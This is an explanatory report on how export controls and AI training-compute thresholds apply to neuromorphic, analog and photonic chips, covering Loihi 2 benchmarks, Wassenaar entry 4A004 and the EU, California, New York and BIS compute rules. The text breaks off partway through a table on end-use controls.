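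Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to run on Loihi 2, using one chip for each of the model's 24 blocks. In preliminary results, the chips generated 41.5 tokens (words or parts of words) per second for a single user, while an H100 running the same model generated about 13. The chips also used about 0.4 joules per token, against about 10 for the H100. The H100's TPP is about 125 times that of the 24 chips combined, so TPP alone would suggest that the H100 was much faster.

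The H100 was mostly idle in this test, which makes the result less impressive. At 16 bits, the model's weights take up 0.74 gigabytes, which an H100 can read in well under a millisecond, yet each token took about 75 milliseconds. Most of that time probably went on software overhead. On a 16,000-token prompt, which the GPU can process in parallel, it handled 84,600 tokens per second, compared with 6,632 for Loihi 2, and used about a quarter as much energy per token as Loihi 2.

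The H100 has 125 times the TPP, but even on the long prompt it was only 13 times as fast. TPP may therefore undervalue Loihi 2 by a factor of about ten on this model, which suits the chip unusually well. Multiplying the chip's score by ten would still give only 53.

Sparser models could widen the gap between TPP and useful speed. In *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained the same model to set small values to zero, which cut its MACs by up to 76%. They project that Loihi 2 would then generate 224 tokens per second, 5.4 times as many as before, with no change in the chip's peak rate. The model's average score on reasoning tests fell from 41.9% to 39.7%. About a fifth of the on-chip MACs remained, so the model was still far more active than the 2% in the example above.

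The speedup is a projection from earlier measurements, and much of the other evidence on spiking language models is similarly indirect. *BiSpikCLM* (2026) reports using 4% to 6% of the usual computation for models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, but its energy figures come from a simulated chip. Richter and colleagues say the model family they used is the only one with a billion parameters that anyone has deployed on this kind of hardware.

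The best measured results come from much smaller tasks. In *All On-Board* (2026), Loihi 2 learned to balance a simulated pole on a cart using less than a thousandth of the energy conventional hardware needed. Such savings could matter a great deal for a drone or a satellite, but TPP doesn't measure energy, and 3A090 mostly targets data-centre chips.

A chip with a low TPP can still have security uses. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, has a SpiNNaker2 system as well as Hala Point. Its *Sandia Deploys SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic System* (2025) gives the SpiNNaker2 system's purpose as exploring how such computers could affect "the nation's most critical nuclear deterrence missions".

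## Controls that name neural, optical and systolic array computers

Intel's Loihi 2 is far below every limit in 3A090, but a company may still need a licence to sell it to China. An older entry on the control list, 4A004, covers 'neural computers', 'optical computers' and 'systolic array computers' regardless of performance. To apply it, an exporter decides whether a machine fits one of three short definitions, without counting operations or choosing a bit length, but today's products fit those definitions badly.

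### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The entry comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that keep common lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018), the members established the lists in 1996 and revise them every year at a plenary meeting, where each change needs consensus. The lists have no legal force, so each member has to write the changes into its own law. BIS does this by amending the Commerce Control List, and it took about ten months to do so after the December 2017 meeting.

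The European Commission updates an annex to the EU's dual-use regulation, and its *EU list of dual-use items* (2025) applies directly in every member state. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) cites the Wassenaar list of 5 December 2024 as one of its sources. The changes took effect in November 2025, about eleven months after that list. Britain keeps its own version of an older EU regulation, and the UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) marks entries from Wassenaar with a W. The UK government notes that the EU regulation applies instead in Northern Ireland.

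The entry for neural, optical and systolic array computers is 4.A.4 on the Wassenaar list and 4A004 on the US, EU and British lists. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department lists the same three classes, although neither Hong Kong nor China is a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

Every change to the Wassenaar lists needs consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block one. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies have added several controls without waiting for Wassenaar. One of these is 4A906, the US entry for quantum computers. As printed in the eCFR, it covers a machine with 34 quantum bits only if its error rate is 0.01% or less, but covers a machine with 2,000 at any error rate. According to an article on Mondaq, the EU's November 2025 update, which covered quantum computing among other things, brought the EU closer to the United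 States, where many of the same controls were already in place. Pitet explains that such updates can include additional commitments as well as the decisions of Wassenaar and similar groups.

Wassenaar still updates its control list, and the University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter Issue 61* (2025) reports that it published a new one on 5 December 2025. In September 2026, the European Commission announced an update to the EU's control list based on Wassenaar's 2025 decisions and on further commitments that EU states had accepted within Wassenaar. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the update adds some advanced chips with "one or more digital processing units". The Council and Parliament had two months to examine it, so it could take effect in mid-November at the earliest. European makers of analog chips will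 then have to work out what "digital" excludes, as American makers do under 3A090.

### The three definitions

The US definitions, which the EU and British lists share, are:

- **Systolic array computers:** "the flow and modification of the data is dynamically controllable" by the user "at the logic gate level".
- **Neural computers:** devices "designed or modified to mimic the behavior of a neuron" or a group of neurons. After an "i.e.", the definition narrows this to devices distinguished by a "hardware capability to modulate the weights and numbers of the interconnections" among many components, "based on previous data".
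- **Optical computers:** computers "designed or modified to use light to represent data". Their "computational logic elements" must also be "based on directly coupled optical devices".

The entry also covers specially designed components and electronic assemblies, so a chip designed for an optical computer can need a licence even if it is not a computer itself.

### Why a TPU is not a systolic array computer

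To engineers, a systolic array is a grid of simple processors that pass numbers to their neighbours in step with a clock. For the toy product from the first section, three cells would hold the weights 2, 1 and 3. The first cell computes 2 × 5 and passes on 10. The second adds 1 × 2 and passes on 12, and the third adds 3 × 1 to reach 15. The first cell can start on the next input as soon as it passes on 10, so all three cells can work at the same time. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an AI chip, had 65,536 such cells in a 256 by 256 grid.

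A TPU is not a 'systolic array computer' under 4A004, even if engineers call it a systolic array. The entry has its own definition, which a TPU does not meet because its users can choose the weights and inputs but cannot change the gates inside a cell or the wires between cells. If TPUs did meet it, every one would need a licence for China, regardless of speed.

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) fits the definition better. Its users set the logic functions after manufacture, and on some models they can change part of the logic while the rest keeps running. The definition therefore excludes most systolic arrays and may include computers that don't contain one. It probably doesn't cover every computer with an FPGA, because programmable chips have a separate entry with numerical limits, and that entry would be largely pointless if 4A004 already covered the machines that use them.

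### Chips that run a network and chips that learn

IBM's HERMES chip shows the difficulty with the term 'neural computers'. Researchers train a network in software and then program its weights into the chip's memory cells. Apart from unwanted drift, those weights do not change when HERMES processes a photograph.

The control is better read as requiring hardware that changes its own connections in response to the data it has processed, which excludes HERMES and other chips that only run trained networks. HERMES could arguably qualify under a broader reading, because its cells are rewritable and its weights came from training data, which is "previous data" in a sense. But a GPU can also store new weights after training, so that reading would cover nearly every AI chip.

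Loihi 2 and BrainScaleS-2 are much stronger candidates because both are designed to imitate neurons and can learn on the chip. Loihi 2 did so with the simulated pole, and BrainScaleS-2 has small processors that adjust its weights.

The phrase "weights and numbers" complicates matters because a chip might change the strength of its connections but not how many it has. Suppose a neuron has the weights 2, 1 and 3 and a threshold of 4, and a learning rule subtracts 1 from a weight whenever its input spikes and the neuron fails to fire. If the second input spikes alone, the neuron doesn't fire and the weight of 1 falls to 0, which leaves two working connections instead of three. Almost any chip that learns can change both weights and numbers if a zero weight counts as a missing connection, but far fewer chips qualify if the hardware has to physically add and remove connections.

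SpiNNaker2 is even harder to classify because its learning rules can run as ordinary software on its Arm cores. GPUs also learn by running software, and do so far faster, but they were not designed to mimic neurons as SpiNNaker2 was. Its classification therefore depends on whether a processor that runs learning software has a "hardware capability" to learn.

The emphasis on hardware makes the control difficult to avoid with a software lock, because a company that disabled learning in its export version would still be shipping the learning circuits. But if the company removed those circuits, the chip would no longer fit the definition and could still run trained networks just as fast.

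### Whether a matrix of light is logic

Photonic processors clearly use light to represent data, but their "computational logic elements" may not be "directly coupled optical devices", because most of these processors use electronics for every nonlinear step. A nonlinear step is one whose output isn't a plain weighted sum of its inputs, such as replacing negative results with zero.

"Directly coupled" most naturally means that light from one device enters the next without first becoming an electrical signal. In a mesh of interferometers, light passes from device to device this way many times before reaching a detector. If "logic elements" just means the parts that compute, such a mesh fits the definition even if electronics do everything else.

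But a passive mesh cannot perform logic in the usual sense. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. In a linear device, the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each one alone. Since an AND gate outputs 0 for either input alone, a linear device that did the same would output 0 + 0 = 0 for both together, instead of 1. A detector and a threshold circuit can produce the correct output, because two beams in step are more than twice as bright as one, but then an electronic circuit performs the logic.

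This makes the definition more likely to exclude hybrids such as Lightmatter's Envise. It also fits the period the entry seems to come from, when laboratories were trying to build optical switches to replace transistors. But an official worried about photonic AI could reasonably reply that multiplication is the main computation in a neural network, and that "based on" doesn't mean "made entirely of".

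The case for excluding the homodyne chip is stronger than the case for excluding a mesh, because the chip's products appear as electric charge at a detector, so even its multiplications don't take place in a chain of optical devices. A network made only of diffractive masks does have directly coupled optical parts, but it may not count as a computer, because each mask is linear and has fixed weights.

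The table compares these judgements with the TPP figures from earlier sections. The figure for the first TPU uses its peak of 92 TOPS at 8 bits.

| Machine | Possible class | Covered by 4A004? | TPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's first TPU | Systolic array | No | 736 |
| HERMES | Neural | Probably not | 505 |
| Loihi 2 | Neural | Probably | 5.3 |
| SpiNNaker2 | Neural | Unclear | 47 |
| Envise | Optical | Probably not | 1,048 |
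| Homodyne chip | Optical | Probably not | 328 to 52,429 |

The machine that best fits 4A004 has the lowest score. The entry was never based on speed, so it is a poor way to find powerful AI hardware.

### Entries for chips and other devices

Category 3 of the list, which covers electronics, also names neural and optical chips. In recent editions, the full text of paragraph 3A001.a.9 is "Neural network integrated circuits", with no definition or performance limit. Read literally, it could cover the AI section of an ordinary phone processor.

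The Bureau of Industry and Security evidently reads 3A001.a.9 narrowly. It lists "neural processors" as examples under 3A991.p, and 3A991 covers only devices that 3A001 does not control, so at least some neural processors must fall outside a.9. The obvious way to separate them would be to borrow the definition in 4A004 and limit a.9 to chips that learn, but that definition formally applies only to 4A004.

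Optical chips have a more precise entry. Paragraph a.6 covers electro-optical and optical integrated circuits designed for signal processing, but only if they contain at least one laser diode, at least one light detector and optical waveguides (channels that guide light). Silicon is poor at producing light, so many photonic processors use a separate laser. A processor chip without its own laser doesn't meet the conditions, even if it does the same computation as a chip that has one. A 2001 edition of the *Commerce Control List* already includes both optical integrated circuits and neural network circuits in 3A001.a.2.

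A less familiar paragraph, 3A001.c.3, covers devices in which sound waves and light interact to process signals or images directly. It expressly includes convolution, which image-recognition networks use to search for a small pattern throughout a picture. It has no speed threshold either, so an optical processor that computes with sound waves in a crystal could need a licence even if it doesn't count as an "optical computer".

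Analog computers also have entries, but they are narrow. 4A101 covers analog computers for missiles if they are ruggedised, radiation-hardened or rated for temperatures from below −45 to above 55 degrees Celsius. 4A994.k covers hybrid computers whose analog-to-digital converters have at least 32 channels and a resolution of 14 bits plus a sign bit, at 200,000 conversions a second or more. HERMES has thousands of channels, but its output converters have only 12 bits, too few for 4A994.k. 4A994 carries only anti-terrorism controls, so it wouldn't require a licence for China anyway.

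### What a licence under 4A004 involves

BIS controls everything in 4A004 for national security reasons, under a column of the country chart that requires a licence for exports to China but not to close US allies. An exception covers shipments worth up to $5,000, but not those to China. A laboratory instrument with one learning chip therefore needs a licence for China on the same basis as a rack of them.

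Technology for developing, producing or using the machines in 4A004 is controlled under entry 4E001, more strictly than the machines themselves. Exporting it requires a licence for every country except Canada, though licence exceptions cover some transfers. US rules also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so a company developing an optical computer could need a licence to let a Chinese engineer work on it in California. Published research is exempt, which leaves most university work outside the controls.

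### Whether 4A004.z can apply to an optical machine

In October 2023, BIS added paragraph 4A004.z for machines that fit 4A004 and "also meet or exceed the performance parameters in 4A090". BIS initially removed these machines from the national security controls, and did the same in several related entries. Adding an advanced chip to a computer could therefore reduce the number of countries for which it needed a licence. BIS restored the controls in April 2024, explaining in a Federal Register correction that exporters might otherwise have inserted a chip just to qualify for the exceptions for advanced computing.

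For unconventional machines, the difficulty is that 4A090 has no performance parameters of its own, only a reference to chips that meet the limits in 3A090. How 4A004.z applies depends on what the machine contains:

- A machine made of lenses, mirrors and masks has no integrated circuits, so it can't meet 4A090 at any speed.
- A machine built from photonic chips has integrated circuits, but if none of them has a digital processing unit, they probably can't fall under 3A090.
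- A photonic machine with an H100 in the same cabinet meets 4A090 because of the H100, whatever the optical part can do.

"Performance parameters" could mean only the TPP and density figures, in which case a photonic chip with a TPP of 4,800 would meet them. The mention of analog computers in 4A090 gives this reading some support. But a note to 3A090 says that classifications such as 4A004.z are "based on the incorporation of an IC" that meets the 3A090 parameters, which weighs against this reading. The same note also mentions items that "otherwise" meet the parameters, so the reading is still arguable, but barely.

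A purely optical machine therefore almost certainly stays outside 4A004.z and avoids the extra controls on advanced computing, though it still needs a licence for China under 4A004.c if it is an 'optical computer'. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule formally widened those extra controls by extending the licence requirement for machines meeting 4A090.a to the whole world, but BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the rule.

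### A ready-made net or a relic

The three classes probably date from the last years of CoCom, the Western export-control group that preceded Wassenaar. Around 1990, all three looked like possible rivals to the conventional supercomputer. Intel was selling an analog neural chip and building a systolic machine with Carnegie Mellon University, while Bell Labs was demonstrating an optical processor.

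Wassenaar has hardly changed 4A004 since. After the 2017 plenary, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the three definitions from the general glossary into 4A004 and changed their quotation marks from double to single, without changing their meaning. 4A004 is not among the 28 entries that BIS revised after the 2018 plenary. The 2017 plenary also raised the performance limit for digital computers in 4A003 from 16 to 29 weighted teraflops, a measure of 64-bit arithmetic. BIS warned that, without a further increase the next year, companies would have to file about 600 more licence applications annually. The limit is now 70 weighted teraflops.

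The members do sometimes delete old entries. In 2017 they dropped certain robots with three-dimensional vision because the link to military capabilities was too weak, and mechanical high-speed cameras because they had become outdated. They could have dropped 4A004 at the same time. Perhaps some members wanted to keep it in reserve, but it is at least as likely that nobody complained because so few companies ever needed a licence under it. Members' proposals are confidential, so an attempt to revise or delete it could have failed without any public record.

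The best argument for keeping the entry is that it is already law in dozens of countries. If someone built a powerful all-optical computer tomorrow, the United States, the EU and Britain could require a licence immediately, without negotiating with Russia or agreeing on how to count an optical operation. A performance limit written for today's machines might miss such a computer. Having the control in many countries matters more for photonics than for GPUs, because companies such as Q.ANT in Germany design photonic processors outside the United States.

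The entry is much less useful for the hardware that companies sell. Photonic products are hybrids, and analog in-memory chips mostly run networks trained elsewhere. Governments could stretch the definitions to cover them, but exporters would have good grounds to object, and different Wassenaar members might stretch them differently. The 'neural computer' definition also probably covers small research chips whose main attraction is low power consumption. 4A004 looks outdated, though it has some value as insurance against a kind of machine that doesn't yet exist commercially.

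Official rulings could reduce the uncertainty, but no published US ruling appears to apply 4A004 to a commercial AI chip. BIS classifies products on request and normally keeps its answers confidential because they contain business information. A company told that its photonic processor is not an "optical computer" has little reason to share that answer with competitors, so each competitor may have to ask BIS separately.

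## Counting analog and optical work toward training-compute thresholds

Some AI laws place duties on a developer once training a model takes more than a set number of operations. These thresholds count all the operations in a training run, whereas TPP measures how many a chip can perform per second. A slow chip can therefore help train a model above the threshold if it runs long enough or alongside enough others. At its peak 16-bit rate, one Nvidia H100 would need about 320 years to perform 10²⁵ operations, the lowest of the thresholds below. One Envise, Lightmatter's photonic processor, would need about 4,800 years, but 10,000 of them, each below every limit in 3A090, could do it in six months.

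A developer whose model exceeds a training-compute threshold can still use any hardware, but has to assess the model's risks, report serious incidents or publish safety documents, depending on the law. For an analog or photonic machine, it is unclear whether multiplications done with currents or light count toward the training-compute total.

### The wording of four thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The European Commission's *Article 51* still gives that figure in its text as of 27 July 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not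 committed to one.

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. In base ten, it would store 6,500 as 65 with an exponent of 2, though computers normally use powers of two. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". An assignment stores a value, so on a literal reading even copying a floating-point number counts.

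California's threshold is ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", a phrase that also appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release such a model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

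California was the first state to enact a law specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York followed with the RAISE Act. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 counted computational operations and mentioned integer and floating-point operations only as examples. Governor Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

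The fourth threshold is an export control. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created entry 4E091, which covers the parameters (mainly weights) of unpublished AI models trained with 10²⁶ or more "operations". BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) defines these as mathematical operations used for training, counted "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a November 2026 rule on data centres removed most of it. The entry has therefore had little practical effect, although its wording is the clearest of the four about unusual hardware.

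| Law | Threshold | What it counts | If the count misses a powerful model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | Floating-point operations | The Commission can designate the model anyway |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Integer or floating-point operations | The legislature can amend the law |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | More than 10²⁶ | Computational operations | The legislature can amend the law |
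| US entry 4E091, never enforced | 10²⁶ or more | Mathematical operations | BIS can amend the entry |

### The argument that analog work counts for nothing

Computers represent integers and floating-point numbers as digits, but a current passing through a memory cell has no digits. Read literally, a threshold that counts integer and floating-point operations therefore excludes analog multiplications, and a developer could use them to train a model of any size without adding to the total.

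This argument is weaker than it looks under the EU Act, because the Act covers any operation "involving" floating-point numbers. Training software normally stores its weights and inputs as floating-point numbers. The array's output converters return binary integers, which the software rescales. For example, a reading of 15 with a scale factor of 2³ becomes 120. The rescaled output fits the Act's description of a floating-point number as an integer of fixed precision scaled by an exponent, so the array's work involves such numbers at both input and output.

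The definition is less clear about how many operations the array performs. When a 256-by-256 array turns 256 numbers into 256 others, that could count as one operation, the multiplication of a vector by a matrix, or as 131,072 operations, at two per multiply-accumulate (MAC). Two per MAC is the better choice because the Commission's formula for language models counts that way. The formula also ignores assignments, which the definition includes, so the Commission evidently doesn't apply the definition word for word.

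A literal reading of the EU definition would also give a score of zero to a model trained entirely with 8-bit integer arithmetic on an ordinary digital chip, because the definition doesn't cover operations on integers alone. Legislators are unlikely to have meant to exempt a model because of its number format. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever their floating-point precision, which also weighs against the literal reading. That instruction doesn't expressly cover analog work, but it removes one of the main difficulties with TPP. Nobody has to decide how many bits a voltage represents, because a 4-bit multiplication counts as much as a 32-bit one.

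The Act's purpose supports counting analog work too. *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for a model's capabilities. According to a European Commission question-and-answer page, the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models. If two models are equally capable, it makes no difference to their users whether transistors or light did the multiplication.

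If a developer in Europe successfully argued that analog operations fall outside the literal definition of a floating-point operation, the presumption would not apply, and the Commission would have to find the model and assess it. But the Commission can designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, however few operations went into it. It can also change the 10²⁵ figure and add benchmarks, and Article 51 mentions better hardware efficiency as a reason to do so. The Commission could add an indicator that suits analog hardware, but changing the definition in Article 3 would probably take new legislation.

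In California the argument is stronger, since the law lists two kinds of operation and gives no official the power to designate a model. The best reply is that the law refers to a "quantity of computing power" greater than 10²⁶ operations, which can be read as using operations as a unit of measurement, whether or not the machine performs them. This reading fits the legislature's findings, in which it said it wanted to track the most advanced systems while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. However, the law carries civil penalties, and a developer could fairly object to paying one for exceeding a limit on operations that its machine never performed.

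Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the law's definitions as "to be updated annually". But the state's Department of Technology recommends changes each year, and the legislature has to enact them. The department could easily recommend adding a few words about equivalent analog or optical operations.

New York's original wording gives little basis for excluding analog and optical work, because it listed integer and floating-point operations only as examples. If the amendments adopted California's phrase, the arguments about California's law also apply in New York. BIS's wording gives almost no basis for excluding this work, because an analog multiplication is a mathematical operation and the developer has to ignore how the hardware implements it.

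The US rule would still have depended on hardware for models trained outside the United States. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that 4E091 reached these models if the training facility, or a major component of it, was subject to US rules and fell under certain entries, mainly 3A090, 4A090 and related ones. A foreign company that trained a model on analog chips outside those entries could have exceeded 10²⁶ operations without coming under this part of the rule.

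### Counting from the model's design

Developers usually estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of data:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. Training has a forward pass, in which the network produces an output, and a backward pass, called backpropagation, which carries the error back through the network to calculate how each weight should change.

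The six can be checked with the toy product from the first section, which has six weights. If the network should have produced 14 and 10 but produced 15 and 9, its errors are 1 and −1.

1. The forward pass multiplies each weight by an input, which takes six MACs.
2. The backward pass multiplies each weight by an error, to find out how the previous layer contributed. For the first input this gives (2 × 1) + (0 × −1) = 2. All three inputs together take six MACs.
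3. It also multiplies each error by each input to find the change for each weight. For the weight of 2 this gives 1 × 5 = 5, so the weight should fall. Adding up these changes over many examples takes another six MACs per example.

That makes 18 MACs, or 36 operations, which is six per weight. BIS's technical note to 4E091 derives the same formula from a single layer. None of these steps depends on whether a transistor, a memory cell or a light beam does the multiplying.

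Training a model with 5 × 10¹¹ parameters on 10¹³ tokens takes 6 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is three times the EU threshold and less than a third of California's.

The formula gives the same total on all hardware only if everyone agrees on P. The Commission recommends it for some dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, but many large models use only some of theirs. If the example model used a tenth of its parameters per token, its total would be 3 × 10²⁴, even on GPUs.

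The formula also leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. The guidelines treat this work as negligible if the number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input, which is true of almost any language model. This condition looks like a mistake, since the research behind the formula compared the input length with the model's width, which is typically in the thousands, rather than its parameter count, which can be in the billions.

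Estimating training compute from the design helps regulators, who want developers to know early whether the rules will apply. According to Recital 112 of the Act, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the computing resources in advance. Under California's law, a company can likewise become a frontier developer as soon as it starts training, based on the computing power it intends to use.

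### Counting from the machine

The guidelines also allow an estimate from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak rate of each chip and U the average share of that peak the run achieves. In one of the Commission's examples, an image model took 200,000 hours of A100 time to train. At a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, that is about 10²³ operations.

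Now suppose a developer trains the 5 × 10¹¹-parameter model on 10,000 hybrid chips. Each has an analog core that can perform 900 trillion operations per second and a digital processor that can perform 100 trillion. The run lasts 7.5 million seconds, or 87 days, and both parts achieve 40% of their peak:

10,000 × 7.5 million × 1,000 trillion × 0.4 = 3 × 10²⁵

This matches the estimate from the design. If the developer counts only the digital processors, H falls to 100 trillion and the total for the same model and training data falls to 3 × 10²⁴, less than a third of the EU threshold.

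The European Commission lets developers use any method, as long as they document their assumptions and the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The guidelines refer to "GPUs or other hardware units", which could include analog chips, and set a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Leaving out nine tenths of the arithmetic is hard to reconcile with that rule, and a developer who also knew the answer from 6 × P × D could hardly call 3 × 10²⁴ their best judgement. However, H is measured in floating-point operations per second, so a developer who took that unit literally could still enter zero for the analog core.

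Utilisation is also harder to define for analog hardware. In its accurate mode, IBM's HERMES chip needs several passes for each multiplication, so it completes only about a quarter as many multiplications per second as in its fast mode, with its arrays just as busy. For work done in the accurate mode, multiplying the fast mode's peak rate by the time the arrays are busy would give about four times the real total. The guidelines let developers leave out calculations that a GPU repeats to save memory, which suggests that repeated analog passes needn't count either.

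A developer that uses different types of chip can miscalculate its training compute if it averages their peak speeds and utilisation separately, even if it leaves nothing out. For example, if it uses equal numbers of digital chips that achieve 80% of a peak of 100 trillion operations per second and analog chips that achieve 20% of a peak of 900 trillion, the real average is 130 trillion operations per second per chip. Multiplying the average peak of 500 trillion by the average utilisation of 50% gives 250 trillion, almost twice as much. The same error can occur with mixed GPUs, although their utilisation usually differs less. Calculating the compute for each chip type separately avoids it.

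Outsiders can do little to catch such errors. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that existing thresholds depend on figures developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. The H100 already has counters that track its floating-point operations, but Ansari rates tamper-resistant metering on the chip as still needing research. Adding the same kind of counter to the digital part of the hybrid chip would not be enough, because it would record only the 3 × 10²⁴ operations done there.

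### Models without a fixed count

The design formula assumes that training consists of a known number of forward and backward passes. Some unconventional systems don't work that way.

One group of these machines computes by settling into a stable state. Microsoft's analog optical computer, for example, sends signals around a loop until they stop changing. A network of this kind can learn by equilibrium propagation, in which it settles once freely and then again with its output nudged towards the right answer. The difference between the two states shows how to change the weights, so there is no separate backward pass. The physical process has no steps to count, and the number of steps in a digital simulation of it can vary.

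If each simulated step takes one MAC per parameter, a model with the same P and D as before would take 9 × 10²⁵ operations at nine steps per token and 4 × 10²⁶ at 40 steps. California's threshold lies between them. The developer would have to decide how accurate the simulation needs to be, even though the machine doesn't run it. As with the lens in the section on photonics, the fairest comparison seems to be the most efficient digital method that reaches the same result, but someone may later find a more efficient one.

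Other physical networks learn by trial and error. The operator changes a weight slightly, runs the network again and keeps the change if the error shrinks. In the toy product, raising the first weight from 2 to 2.1 changes the first output from 15 to 15.5. If the target is 14, this increases the error, so the weight should go down instead. Testing all six weights this way takes the original run plus one for each weight, or 42 MACs, compared with 18 for backpropagation.

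For a network with 1,000 weights, disturbing one weight at a time takes about 2 million operations per training example, while backpropagation takes 6,000. The forward passes are easy to count, but the total is no longer a good indicator of capability, because a slower learning method can make the count for the same network over 300 times higher. Practical methods disturb many weights at once, which takes fewer operations per step but usually requires more steps.

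The value of P can be unclear. An operator might adjust 100 settings on an optical device whose behaviour would take a million operations to simulate. With P set to 100, the formula would leave out nearly all of the material's computation.

The operation count for spiking models is uncertain for a different reason, because it depends on how many neurons fire. If 2% of a model's inputs are active at each time step, and its backward pass is equally sparse, 10 steps per token give a fifth of the dense count and 20 steps give two fifths. Activity can also change during training, so the developer may not know the total until the run ends. BIS's instruction to disregard the implementation could support using the dense count. The Commission asks for the number of operations in each pass, which fits the sparse count better. Models that use only some of their parameters per token are a reasonable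 precedent for using the sparse count.

| Training of a model with 5 × 10¹¹ parameters on 10¹³ tokens | Operations | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional, dense | 3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Settling, nine simulated steps | 9 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Settling, 40 simulated steps | 4 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Spiking, 2% active, ten time steps | 6 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Spiking, 2% active, 20 time steps | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

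For models trained on analog or optical hardware, the EU's power to designate a model by its capabilities is more useful than any refinement of the compute count. California has no equivalent power, so a developer could choose among several defensible compute totals under its law.

### What developers have trained on such hardware

The best-known models linked to unconventional chips, including SpikingBrain and the networks that run on HERMES, were trained on digital hardware. Loihi 2 used on-chip learning to balance a simulated pole, but it is also a digital chip.

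In 2024, a French-led team that included the company LightOn gave probably the most striking optical demonstration, training language and vision models, the largest with more than a billion parameters. An optical device multiplied the final error by fixed random numbers and sent the results directly to each layer, instead of passing errors back layer by layer. Digital hardware still did the forward passes and calculated the weight changes, so light replaced roughly two of the six operations per parameter. If the developer of the 3 × 10²⁵ model used this method and left out the optical work, the count would still be about 2 × 10²⁵, above the EU threshold.

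A billion-parameter model is also far too small to reach the thresholds in any realistic run. At six operations per parameter for each training token, it would need more than 10¹⁵ tokens to pass 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times as many as in the example above.

When a developer builds on existing weights, the European Commission's guidelines add the compute that went into them, even if the new model runs on different hardware. Converting an existing model into SpikingBrain2.0 took under 7,000 hours of A100 time, or about 4 × 10²¹ operations on the Commission's assumptions about that chip, but the original model's training compute would count too. California's law similarly includes both the original training run and later modifications.

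Analog and photonic chips may generate data for large training runs before they are used to adjust weights in them. Generating text requires only forward passes, which these chips are mainly designed for, and takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Suppose a model with 5 × 10¹¹ parameters generates 5 × 10¹² tokens on photonic hardware, which takes 5 × 10²⁴ operations. A developer then uses GPUs to train a smaller model, with 2 × 10¹¹ parameters, on this text, which takes another 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

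In the EU, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold, because the guidelines count the compute used to generate training data that isn't publicly accessible, including discarded samples. Without the photonic work, the total would be only 6 × 10²⁴. California's definition mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not synthetic data, so compute used to generate data might not count there, whatever hardware it runs on. BIS's definition would have counted the data generation in this example, as well as the operations used to train the larger model if that model's weights were unpublished.

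## End-use and end-user controls when the performance number does not apply

A chip below every limit in 3A090 can still need a licence because of who is buying it or what the buyer plans to do with it. These rules are in part 744 of the US export regulations. Most of them do not use TPP, so nobody has to decide how many operations a photonic chip performs in order to apply them. They depend on facts about the buyer, which the exporter may not know.

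A hypothetical sale shows how end-use and end-user controls work. An American company makes a photonic accelerator that performs 150 TOPS on 8-bit inputs. Even if every optical operation counts, its TPP is 1,200, so 3A090 does not cover it. It falls under the lower-tier entry 3A991.p, which does not require a licence for China, and the company has concluded that it is not an 'optical computer' under 4A004. A private cloud company in Shanghai orders 12,000 of these accelerators. Together they have a TPP of 14.4 million, about as much as 900 H100s.

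All the controls in the table can apply to China, although the other countries they cover vary.

| Control | Items covered | Trigger | What the exporter must know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supercomputers (§ 744.23) | Chips and computers in certain entries, including 3A991 | Use in a supercomputer | That the item will go into one |
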